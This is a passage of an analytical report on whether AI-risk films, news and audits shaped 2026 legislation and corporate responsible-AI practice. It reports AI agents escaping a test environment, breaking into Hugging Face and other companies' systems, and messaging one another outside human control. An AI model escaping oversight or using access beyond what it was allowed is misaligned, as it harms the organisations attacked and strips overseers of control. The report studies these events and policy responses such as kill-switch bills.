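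Well-known cases also get exaggerated as they are retold. In a 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Tristan Harris said that *The AI Doc* was inspired by *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that more than 100 million Americans watched in November 1983. He said that after Reagan's summit with Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik, the White House sent the film's director a note saying the film had helped make the summit possible. But the director, Nicholas Meyer, said in 2010 that the story of the White House message was a myth. Reagan did write in his diary that the film had left him depressed. Weinberg's denial that films had changed Reagan's nuclear policy applies to this film too, although a loyal former aide has reason to present the president as a man of settled convictions.

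This can happen without anyone lying. An aide like Reed offers a reporter a colourful detail, and the reporter includes it because readers know Tom Cruise better than they know executive orders. Other outlets turn the detail into a headline, which filmmakers and campaigners then cite when they raise money for the next film. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work in Hollywood, told MEL Magazine that many scientific consultants take part in films to frighten the public into supporting their cause. He called this "the WarGames Effect", a name that in itself encourages people to expect the next film to work as *WarGames* did.

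For a fairer test, a researcher could list every AI-risk film, book or podcast that a group of officials is known to have seen, read or heard, and then check what each official did over the following year. Researchers could also take a sample of decisions about AI and ask the people who drafted them what they had relied on. Both methods would include cases where a work failed to influence a decision, which collections of anecdotes leave out.

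## Did media or real incidents turn legislators towards AI risk in 2026?

It is hard to tell how much media contributed to Congress's sudden interest in AI risk in 2026, because several other possible causes arrived at almost the same time. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that by September, after years of limited action, members of both parties were promoting new rules for AI. A documentary had warned about AI that spring, AI agents had broken into real companies' systems over the summer, people inside the AI companies were saying publicly that their work could kill everyone, and an election was due in November.

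To help separate the influence of media from that of real incidents, we can check whether each came before legislators turned towards AI risk, whether legislators give it as a reason, and whether legislators who had not been exposed to it also turned towards AI risk.

### From the spring films to the autumn bills

*The AI Doc* premiered in January and opened in American cinemas on 27 March. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* describes a more immediate worry that people on Capitol Hill also had that spring, an AI model supposedly too dangerous for the public.

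In July, OpenAI disclosed that more than 1,000 of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had entered other companies' systems.

On 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system, and would require companies to keep the technical ability to do so (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a republished BBC report). On 10 August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to stop developing more powerful AI (Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026)).

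Sanders went further on 3 September, when he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and would send people who broke the ban to prison for up to 20 years.

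The Labour MP Alex Sobel brought a similar bill to the British parliament. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) had covered both bans by 8 September, the day the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon posted his warning on X. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development.

*The AI Doc* came to Netflix on 15 September, a week after Coxon's post. People can easily confuse it with *AI Gone Wild*, a Netflix documentary about the Hugging Face break-in. *AI Gone Wild* came out on 12 October, too late to have influenced any of these bills (Pozirekides, 2026, *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack*).

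Sanders arranged a private one-hour briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September, the day after the Netflix release. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* listed three speakers: the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the break-in. Nobody from the AI companies was due to speak, whereas technology executives had taken part in the Senate's AI forums in 2023. The article appeared before the event, so it is evidence of whom Sanders wanted senators to hear, but not of how many came or what they thought.

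### The reasons sponsors gave

Sponsors mostly talked about the incidents. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and Lieu also mentioned the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. In his August letter, Sanders cited "human loss of control" and researchers' use of AI to create new viruses. In a television interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar said that almost every few days another company seemed to admit that its models had escaped human control.

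Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders in September asking for a vote on their bill to evaluate AI systems. They said recent break-ins by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported the letter a week after Coxon's post, but the passages it quotes are about the break-ins, not his warning.

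Sobel made a more general argument to parliament. He said that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, and called it "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

None of these sponsors mentioned a film in these statements. This is evidence that *The AI Doc* didn't influence them, but weaker evidence than it seems, because a senator who wants to be taken seriously will naturally cite a crime against a real company before a documentary, even if the documentary made a stronger impression. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had worried for years about sounding like science fiction, and Sanders had the same concern. In December 2025 he told CNN that "the science-fiction fear of AI running the world" was "not quite so outrageous" (Bowden, in *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*).

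The incidents also gave politicians some of the alarming material that a film usually provides, and Sen. Bernie Sanders could tell voters that it was true. His office's announcement of the proposed ban, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes messages that the escaped agents had sent one another, including "We should obey collective".

### Several sponsors were worried already

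That CNN interview also complicates the case that the incidents turned legislators towards AI risk. Sanders was calling for a pause in AI development seven months before the July disclosures, but he spoke mostly about jobs, the wealth of technology billionaires and children who turn to chatbots for emotional support. Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 he was still pressing for limits on data centres and protection for workers, as well as cooperation with China on AI safety. By August he was asking for much the same pause, arguing that people were losing control of the machines. The incidents probably changed his argument and made it more urgent, but he already wanted a pause before they were disclosed.

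Hawley had been working on the subject even longer. He had introduced two AI bills by early October 2025, which Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) criticized. The evaluation bill he was promoting a year later dates from the same autumn. One of his stated aims in 2025 was to let parents sue when AI products harm their children.

Britain offers something close to a comparison group, because more than 100 parliamentarians there were asking for binding rules on the most advanced AI in December 2025, before *The AI Doc* had premiered and before any of the break-ins (Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*). In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's ban, and the government replied that a ban wasn't the right approach (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No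 10 says no*). A ban is a much stronger demand than binding rules, so the smaller number doesn't mean that support fell.

ControlAI, a non-profit that warns about extinction from superintelligent AI, coordinated the December campaign. It also wrote Sobel's bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer and published the text on its website as *UK ASI Draft Bill* before he introduced it. According to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, it backed a proposal by the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones for a British "kill switch" law. In the United States, it publicly supported Lieu and Moran's bill. Legislators don't usually name a lobby group as their reason for acting, so a study of their speeches alone would miss this cause almost completely.

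Sobel had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. He also chairs parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which in September called for a broad AI bill for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), he said that people should know when AI is used in decisions about them and have a remedy if something goes wrong.

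### What each cause can explain

The Netflix release came too late to explain most of the change. Lieu and Moran had introduced their bill nearly eight weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar had announced theirs twelve days earlier, and dozens of members had already responded to Coxon. At most, the release could have kept the subject in the news.

The film was released in cinemas on 27 March, almost four months before the Kill Switch Act, and the sponsors who came forward in July talked about a recent event. If the film alone had moved them, we would expect some of them to have acted in April or May. There is no record of which members had seen it by July, so we can't compare them with those who hadn't.

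The incidents are the best explanation for the timing and content of the Kill Switch Act. AI agents had just escaped control, and a power to switch off such systems is an obvious response. The sponsors may still have had some of the text ready, because the bill contains a reporting duty and a series of steps from "initial slow down to a full shutdown", which is a lot to draft in a hurry.

The incidents alone can't explain why so many members became interested in the second week of September, weeks after the first disclosures. In late August, Axios asked possible Democratic candidates for the 2028 presidential election about Sanders's proposed pause, and none embraced it. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, said, "A pause is fine — but then what?" (Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026)). The candidates had presumably heard about the break-ins by then. The insiders'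 warnings fit the September surge much more closely, and Solender credits them with reviving older bills, including Lieu and Moran's.

The warnings and the incidents probably also strengthened each other. Coxon's claim would have been easier to dismiss in March, when no AI company had admitted to anything like the Hugging Face attack. The break-ins might have looked like a problem for security engineers if people who build AI systems hadn't said they were afraid of them. If so, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the change each one caused, because neither would have had the same effect alone.

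Elections gave members of Congress another reason to speak about AI. Opposition to data centres was already popular with progressives, and one Democratic challenger told Semafor that AI was an environmental and social justice issue as well as an economic one (*Sanders-backed progressives try to make AI the new AIPAC*). Semafor also reported that Casar was promoting the superintelligence ban to reporters alongside data privacy and a tax on AI. When the ban's sponsors presented their legislation on 23 September, Sanders said that "candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). He may be sincere, but a politician who expects to lose a vote may still introduce a bill to give candidates something to campaign on.

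The change was also mostly in how much attention legislators paid to AI risk. In September the House had only a few days left before a six-week recess, and the Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned no broad AI legislation. Many Democrats were already talking about what they would do in 2027 if they won a majority, Solender reported. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, whose guidelines for companies would be voluntary, according to Common Dreams.

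### Did films prepare people to see the incidents as warnings?

*The AI Doc* might still have influenced legislators in a way these dates wouldn't show. A legislator or aide who watched it in the spring could have paid little attention at first, then remembered it in July. The film might have led them to see the break-in as the first sign of AI escaping human control, as its interviewees feared, rather than as one company's poor security, which is how someone who had never thought about that risk might see it. The legislator might honestly name the incident as the reason for acting, even though the film would have shaped how they understood it.

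*The AI Doc* could plausibly have prepared legislators to take the July incident seriously, but several facts make that explanation less necessary. OpenAI itself called the incident "unprecedented", so legislators didn't need a film to recognize that it was serious. Sanders was thinking about science-fiction fears before the film premiered, and almost everyone in Congress has grown up with stories about machines that turn on their makers. If fiction did prepare legislators, older films such as *The Terminator*, released about forty years before Daniel Roher's, could have done so.

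The incidents may also have drawn attention to the film by making it seem topical again. When Roher and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology went on Democracy Now! in October, the programme introduced the documentary by mentioning the hacks that had happened since its release in the spring. A rise in the film's audience that autumn would therefore be poor evidence that it had caused the alarm.

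An experiment could test the idea fairly well. Researchers would randomly assign half of a group of congressional staff to watch *The AI Doc* and the other half to watch an unrelated documentary. Some weeks later, everyone would read the same plain account of an invented incident, because the real one is too well known, and say whether it was mainly a security failure or a sign that people were losing control of AI. If those who had seen *The AI Doc* were clearly more likely to choose loss of control, the film can prepare an audience to see an incident that way.

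That still wouldn't prove it did so in 2026. For that, researchers would need messages or notes from July in which staff connected the break-in with the film, or interviews with staff about what they had watched and when. They could also check whether offices got more letters about the break-in from districts where more people had seen the film, much as researchers compared towns that did and didn't screen *Gasland*. This would be weaker evidence than the notes, because those districts may already have had more people worried about AI.

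### Republicans who suspected the companies

Many Republicans were unmoved by the insiders' warnings because they thought the companies stood to gain. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he saw "rent-seeking by giant companies", meaning they wanted government rules to protect them from new competitors. Rick Scott of Florida said businesses had often asked him for regulation when he was governor, and he took this to mean they didn't want competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would sell later. All three spoke to the reporter Matt Laslo for Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026).

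They had some evidence on their side. The Next Web reported that in the week before the Senate briefing, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on requirements it says it already meets, while a political fund financed by OpenAI's president was spending money to oppose state regulation. A large company can afford lawyers and safety tests that might ruin a small one. Suspicion of the warnings extends beyond Republicans. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes the argument that predictions of doom are another kind of hype for the industry.

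But the theory explains the companies' preferred rules much better than it explains the warnings or the bills. Coxon had given up his equity, and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the government to support an international effort to pace AI development, though most of them would presumably lose money if their employers slowed down. The break-ins embarrassed the companies, and outside researchers, not OpenAI, discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki. It would make no sense for the companies to lobby for Sanders and Casar's bill, which would let the government dissolve a company and imprison its staff.

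Scott raised a different doubt, about sincerity, saying that people with families shouldn't build something that will kill their families. That is a fair moral challenge to anyone who works at these companies, but someone who does dangerous work for bad reasons can still be right about the danger.

President Trump was more dismissive. In a post that Solender linked to, he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and said that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy". This is hard to reconcile with Cruz's argument that regulation would secure the leading companies' dominance, although a weak law might do that and a strong one might bankrupt them.

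Budd wanted the companies to put their engineering effort into safety but saw no reason to slow down while China kept going. Johnson likewise warned against smothering American innovation. A more frightening film might change very little for these Republicans, because they could accept that AI is dangerous and still think a pause would be worse. Hawley and Moran show that the party wasn't united, though Moran also wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

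### The charge that somebody timed the film

Other critics were suspicious of the Netflix release. In *What Are the Odds?* (2026), Kyle Becker, a commentator at the conservative site RedState, asked how likely it was that a documentary three years in the making would appear just as a "kill switch" bill reached Congress. Some people online called the film "propaganda", and The News International's *Netflix’s ‘The AI Doc’ sparks questions over its release timing* (2026) repeated talk of funding from the Open Society and Ford foundations.

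Advocates hoped to use the film's release to influence legislation. In *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026), the Center for Humane Technology asked readers to host screenings and help create "massive public pressure" to change the law. The Alliance for Secure AI, which had hosted a screening in the spring, also endorsed the Kill Switch Act. So some of the same people were openly promoting both the film and the legislation.

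That is ordinary campaigning, and it doesn't show that anyone chose the release date to help a bill. The film had already been in cinemas and on Peacock. Its makers couldn't have known during three years of production that OpenAI's agents would attack Hugging Face in July or that Coxon would resign in September. Lieu and Moran's bill was almost two months old when the film reached Netflix. There were so many AI bills and warnings that month that almost any release date would have fallen close to one.

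A commercial motive is easier to believe. Netflix says the series that includes *AI Gone Wild* "arrives at the height of the conversation", so it likes to release documentaries while people are talking about their subject. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who appears in the film, complained that it distorted the attack and that its makers had wanted to scare people, according to Benchmark.pl's *Szef Hugging Face krytykuje dokument Netflixa* (2026).

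The contract for *The AI Doc* would settle much of the argument about timing. If Netflix set the September date before July, the incidents and the bills can't have influenced that decision. If Netflix chose the date in late August or September, it was probably responding to the news, but only messages between Netflix and the campaigners or legislators could show that the decision had a political purpose.

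## How do public media affect responsible-AI teams inside companies?

Responsible-AI teams work much more closely with the products than legislators do. They can test a model for bias, ask for more time or advise against a launch, but a product manager usually decides whether to follow their advice. From a film or news story, these staff might learn about a harm they hadn't considered, get an argument to use with managers, or find a risk to add to the list they check.

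Nearly all the evidence comes from asking staff. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and only two included controlled experiments. Researchers therefore know much more about what staff think persuades managers than about what actually persuades them.

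### How staff learn about AI's harms

Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024), in *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, interviewed 16 practitioners at four technology companies and 24 people who had made training material on responsible AI. Most had learned about responsible AI at work, often by looking for material on their own. They took online courses and read research papers and books such as *Algorithms of Oppression* and *Race After Technology*. Some searched social media for articles about AI systems that had failed or hurt people.

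What people on these teams found online depended on whom they followed. One product manager described "tapping into the sort of academic influencer community online" as part of the job, mostly by following people on Twitter. The manager worried about picking up claims with no basis in research and wanted to know whom to trust.

Another product manager first thought about the subject because of Instagram. Friends were posting portraits they had made with Lensa, an AI app, while artists protested that a company had trained the model on their work without asking. A relative of the manager who worked in that field had also spoken out. The posts might have had less effect without the relative.

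Madaio and colleagues mention documentaries once, in a list of outside sources practitioners learn from, and never mention podcasts. This is weak evidence that films and podcasts don't matter, because the interviewers asked how people had learned, not whether they had seen particular films, and few people would think to mention a documentary from three years ago. The participants were also unusual because they already had some experience with responsible AI, and 35 of the 40 worked in the United States.

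A film could also reach a team through a single enthusiast. To study how colleagues learn from one another, Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio (2025), in *The Conduit by which Change Happens*, held workshops with 21 people who teach responsible AI inside companies. Participants described reading groups, newsletters and team chats, and several had become informal teachers because colleagues kept asking them questions. But employers want this learning to be quick. One trainer had to design an exercise that anyone could finish in 45 minutes to an hour, and another considered making a five-minute video. It could be hard to get the same audience to watch a feature-length documentary.

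Public discussion seems to matter more in some countries than in others. Deng and colleagues found that many practitioners in the United States and Britain first became aware of responsible AI through company policies and public debate, while those in the European Union more often mentioned regulation, especially its data protection law. In another study in the review, a researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and the practitioners thought people had come to take AI ethics more seriously. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds and many companies wrote new policies, so it is hard to tell how much of this change the media caused.

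*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a study of practitioners who weren't already keen on responsible AI, comes closest to testing the effect of stories. The researchers gave some participants stories about harm from AI and compared them with a group that got none. Some people who had treated harm assessments as paperwork began to connect the stories with gaps in their own work. In the comparison group, one participant asked, "Okay, is this the end of it?" The researchers thought the story group had learned strikingly more, but said the sample was too small for statistical claims. They had also prepared the stories for this exercise, whereas a public film is seldom about anything like the viewer's own product.

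### "What if ProPublica found out?"

Staff who know about a problem still need time and money to deal with it. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations in late 2019. They found that most of the organisations acted only under outside pressure. The most common incentives were "catastrophic media attention" and the media's falling tolerance for the status quo. Some staff raised the threat of bad press in meetings by asking, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, had alleged in 2016 that COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, was biased against Black people.

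The press can influence a company without publishing anything. If a manager delays a launch because a reporter might write about it, people outside the company may never know. Researchers who count published articles would miss this effect.

Several interviewees said their leaders saw reputational risk as the biggest incentive for this work. But Rakova and colleagues don't report how often the ProPublica question helped anyone get time or money. Evidence from inside the company also mattered. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models it was about to release. Eleven of the 26 interviewees were still doing this work outside their official jobs.

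Staff in another set of interviews mostly argued instead that their work would improve the product. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. They found that product managers controlled the time and resources, and resisted anything that might delay a launch. One interviewee, whom they call Kate, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams. She told them she was there to help them make a better product, because "everyone can get behind making better products".

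Some managers wanted numbers. An intern at a company that relied on user engagement had to look for proof that ignoring a harm would lose the company more money than limiting it, but he never saw evidence that strong. News stories can describe people hurt by a product, but they can rarely provide that kind of figure.

Bad publicity doesn't always reach the people in charge. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely came up. Yet academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He may not have heard about the criticism, may have disagreed with it, or may not have wanted to discuss it with a researcher.

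News coverage can also discourage staff. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, whose departure from Google had made headlines, as an example of the risk that people from marginalised backgrounds take in this field. The coverage embarrassed Google, but it may have made employees elsewhere less willing to speak out.

More recent interviews suggest that staff still use embarrassing stories, but as one method among many. *RAI Advocacy* (Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2025) describes 14 strategies from interviews with 22 advocates of responsible AI, 16 of whom worked at the same company. Some advocates reminded colleagues of cases that were well known inside the company and had appeared in the media. One would explain what had happened, admit that it was embarrassing, and offer to help the team avoid repeating it.

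Others preferred to rely on company rules. One said a review committee could tell a team to meet a minimum standard "or you cannot ship", and another said such policies saved having to argue for the work each time. Several avoided the term "responsible AI" because it put product teams on the defensive. When one advocate presented what customers cared about, an executive took it as an accusation that the technology was racist. A frightening film about the company's product could easily get a worse reaction than that mild business presentation did.

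Deng and colleagues list reputation among the arguments that practitioners use to win support, along with regulation, customer demand and making the work easier. They also cite earlier researchers' warnings that companies sometimes adopt fairness tools mainly for public relations. A manager who worries mainly about bad press may approve only enough work to prevent it.

### Turning news stories into a list of harms

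A responsible-AI team can only test for harms that someone has thought of. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) argue that news coverage can help identify them, because experts tend to miss risks outside their own experience and companies may concentrate on the risks that are easiest to fix. Journalists don't work for the companies and can talk to the people affected.

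In a second paper, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, explain how to do this for six countries. They chose 40 search terms, some from New York Times articles about AI and some from a database of AI failures, and searched a global news archive for articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. After they removed press releases and news aggregators, about 178,000 links remained. Many of the articles had disappeared or were behind paywalls, so they could download only 31,252.

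They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify articles that described an effect of AI on people or society, and to summarise every negative effect it found. This yielded a list of 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles. The model also sorted the harms into seven categories from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) repository that combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. The researchers checked samples by hand at each stage. When they compared 50 articles with their summaries, they found problems with two.

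The two largest categories were malicious use, which includes disinformation and cyberattacks, and economic, social and environmental harm. Each figure is the percentage of a country's articles that mentioned that kind of harm, and an article could count towards both.

| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% |
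| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% |

A company that drew its list of AI risks from American articles would put jobs, inequality and the environment at the top, while one that used Australian articles would put misuse first. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 25.9% of the Israeli articles and 15.5% of the Indian ones. The sample included only free-to-read articles in English, which left out everything published in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali, so the difference doesn't mean that AI discriminates less in India.

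Politics affected the results even within one country. Discrimination and toxic content were covered in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning American outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones, but the two groups often wrote about different problems. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT was skewed against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about a face recognition error that led police to wrongly arrest a woman who was eight months pregnant. A team that looked only at the totals would not know which of these problems to test for.

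Outlets on the left and right also described failures of AI safety differently. Those on the right wrote more about AI that might cause human extinction, while those on the left wrote more about systems with weak safeguards. Only 5.8% of the American articles came from the right, compared with 53.4% from the centre-left, so a simple count of articles mostly reflects what centre-left editors chose to publish.

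This method is better for finding harms than for ranking them. The number of articles about a harm depends on what interests readers and what reporters can find out, so a rare but spectacular failure may get more coverage than a common one. In the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues ranked existential risk fifth of six categories by how often it appeared in the news, but that ranking is very little evidence of how likely it is. The six-country results also don't come from a company that had tried the method, so they can't show whether such a list would change what a team tests.

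### The companies named in *Gender Shades*

The best evidence that publicity changes AI products comes from software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which owns Face++. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Their paper, *Gender Shades*, appeared in February 2018 and got a lot of news coverage.

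The products worked much better on some people than on others. Face++ misclassified 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.5% of darker-skinned women. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, uses these figures to show why auditors should look at skin colour and gender together. In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three products on the same photographs and added two that the first audit hadn't covered, one from Amazon and one from Kairos. They published the results in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*.

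| Company | In the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit had released new versions that performed much better. In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which were not in that audit, still made about as many mistakes with darker-skinned women as those three had the year before. If the whole industry had simply been improving, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too.

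However, nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so we don't know how much they had changed. The researchers also didn't choose the companies at random, and IBM and Microsoft may have had more staff to work on the problem. A company that knew how the audit worked could also have improved its software more on the kind of photograph the audit used than in everyday use.

The comparison also can't show whether companies responded to embarrassment or to the information itself. Buolamwini and Gebru gave the companies their results before publishing them, and an engineer who had never checked the error rate for darker-skinned women might have fixed it without press coverage. To isolate the effect of publicity, researchers would have to send the same private report to a group of companies and then publicly name a random subset of them.

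Amazon's later response strengthens the case for public audits. The company disputed the findings of *Actionable Auditing* but later updated its product. *Saving Face* (2020) describes another test, using photographs of celebrities, in which the gap between the highest and lowest group error rates was 0.5 percentage points at Amazon, 0.25 at Microsoft, and 19.1 at Clarifai, which the earlier audits hadn't covered. The photographs were different from those in the earlier test, so Amazon's two results aren't directly comparable, but all three companies took the celebrity test under the same conditions.

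The celebrity test also covered the closely related task of estimating a person's age. Microsoft and Amazon had nearly eliminated the gap that had been in the news, but the gap in age estimation was more than 29 points at both companies, and darker-skinned women again had the highest error rate. *Saving Face* suggests that audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors check in public. We would expect this if managers respond mainly to the risk of a particular headline.

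### *Coded Bias* came after the fixes

*Coded Bias*, a documentary directed by Shalini Kantayya, made Buolamwini's work known to many more people. It shows how that work began, when face-detection software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. The film premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2020, well over a year after the three companies in the first audit had updated their products, so it did not prompt those updates.

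The film's dates fit a later set of decisions slightly better. In June 2020, IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon barred police from using its product for a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to American police until there was a federal law. These concessions were much bigger than a software update because they meant giving up customers. *Two-Face* (2021), a later audit of face recognition, counts IBM's decision among the good effects of audits like *Gender Shades*.

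But all three announcements came within three weeks of the police killing of George Floyd, during protests across the country, and IBM's chief executive explained the decision in a letter to Congress about racial justice. The audits, which had been public for more than a year, probably helped make face recognition an obvious thing to give up, but the protests explain the timing. *Coded Bias* had been shown mainly at festivals by then and didn't reach Netflix until April 2021. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely the following month without explaining why. The film could have influenced that decision, but the only evidence is the timing.

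### Google's promise not to build weapons

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Gizmodo revealed this in March 2018. By early April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". They argued that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand" and make it harder to hire people, at a time of "growing fears of biased and weaponized AI".

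This was much the same argument as the ProPublica question, but thousands of people supported it. *Slaughterbots* had come out less than five months earlier and may have contributed to the fears they mentioned, but their letter doesn't refer to any film. Noel Sharkey's International Committee for Robot Arms Control organised a letter from academics supporting them.

Google's leaders were worried about the press months before the protest. While they were deciding how to announce the contract, Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, emailed colleagues advising them to avoid mentioning AI and warning that weaponised AI would be "red meat to the media". The New York Times published the email in May 2018. Fear of bad coverage made Google more secretive at first, but didn't stop it from taking the work.

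On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. A week later Pichai published AI principles in which the company promised not to build weapons, or surveillance that broke international norms, though it would continue other work with the military. Employees had asked for a cancellation and a policy, and within about two months they largely had both. This is good evidence that their protest changed a decision. The press's contribution is harder to judge. Reporters made the dispute public, but Google most needed to satisfy its own employees. It had to worry about losing engineers, and about a dozen had reportedly resigned.

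On 4 February 2025, Google removed its list of things it wouldn't build, including weapons, less than seven years after making that promise. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. Staff protests had also become less effective by then. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract.

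Because Google had made the promise voluntarily, it needed no one else's agreement to withdraw it. A company's principles may also mean little to its employees. A trainer told Madaio and colleagues that employees at one unidentified company knew it had AI principles but couldn't name any of them.

### What responsible-AI teams can do now

Public pressure seems to have a longer effect when a company responds by making a rule or giving someone responsibility for the work. Early studies found that developers usually tested for bias after a public incident or because one person insisted on it. Deng and colleagues report that many practitioners in studies since 2023 describe established procedures, and that companies have created specialised roles and review boards, which can remain after media attention fades. But regulation, customers and the spread of generative AI have also encouraged these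 changes, and no study separates the media's effect from these other influences.

Responsible-AI teams are still weak. More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review found that companies often gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Recent studies report some improvement in staffing, but also large differences between responsible-AI teams and the people who build the products. The review doesn't include a total number of people doing this work, so it doesn't establish whether the teams grew or shrank overall.

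Only eight of the 22 responsible-AI advocates whom Duran and colleagues interviewed had that work in their job descriptions. One described the strain of asking for resources and "getting shut down over and over again". Others had started to work mainly with colleagues who already cared, which saves energy but leaves the most resistant teams alone. Frequent reorganisations make advocacy harder. An intern told Ali and colleagues about having three bosses in three months. A manager persuaded by a news story may be in charge of something else by the time the work begins.

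The research is also slightly out of date, because Deng and colleagues stopped collecting studies in August 2025, before the break-ins by AI agents and the insiders' warnings of 2026. Those events may have given responsible-AI teams more power or led companies to fund security staff instead. Most of the studies included people in the United States, and only nine included anyone in Asia.

No known study measures how films, podcasts or books about human extinction affect responsible-AI teams. Research on these teams is mostly about bias, privacy and explaining what models do. Some staff may regard extinction as a separate subject, or even a distraction from the harms they work on. There is some evidence that people at AI companies influence public media, since Tristan Harris made *The AI Dilemma* after some of them asked for his help.

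The results of *Gender Shades* are weak evidence of what a film like *The AI Doc* would do. Buolamwini and Gebru gave each company an error rate that its engineers could check, reduce and have tested again the following year. An employee frightened by the film has nothing as specific to show a product manager, and would still have to work out which test to run or which feature to delay.

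## Do AI-risk media distort policy priorities?

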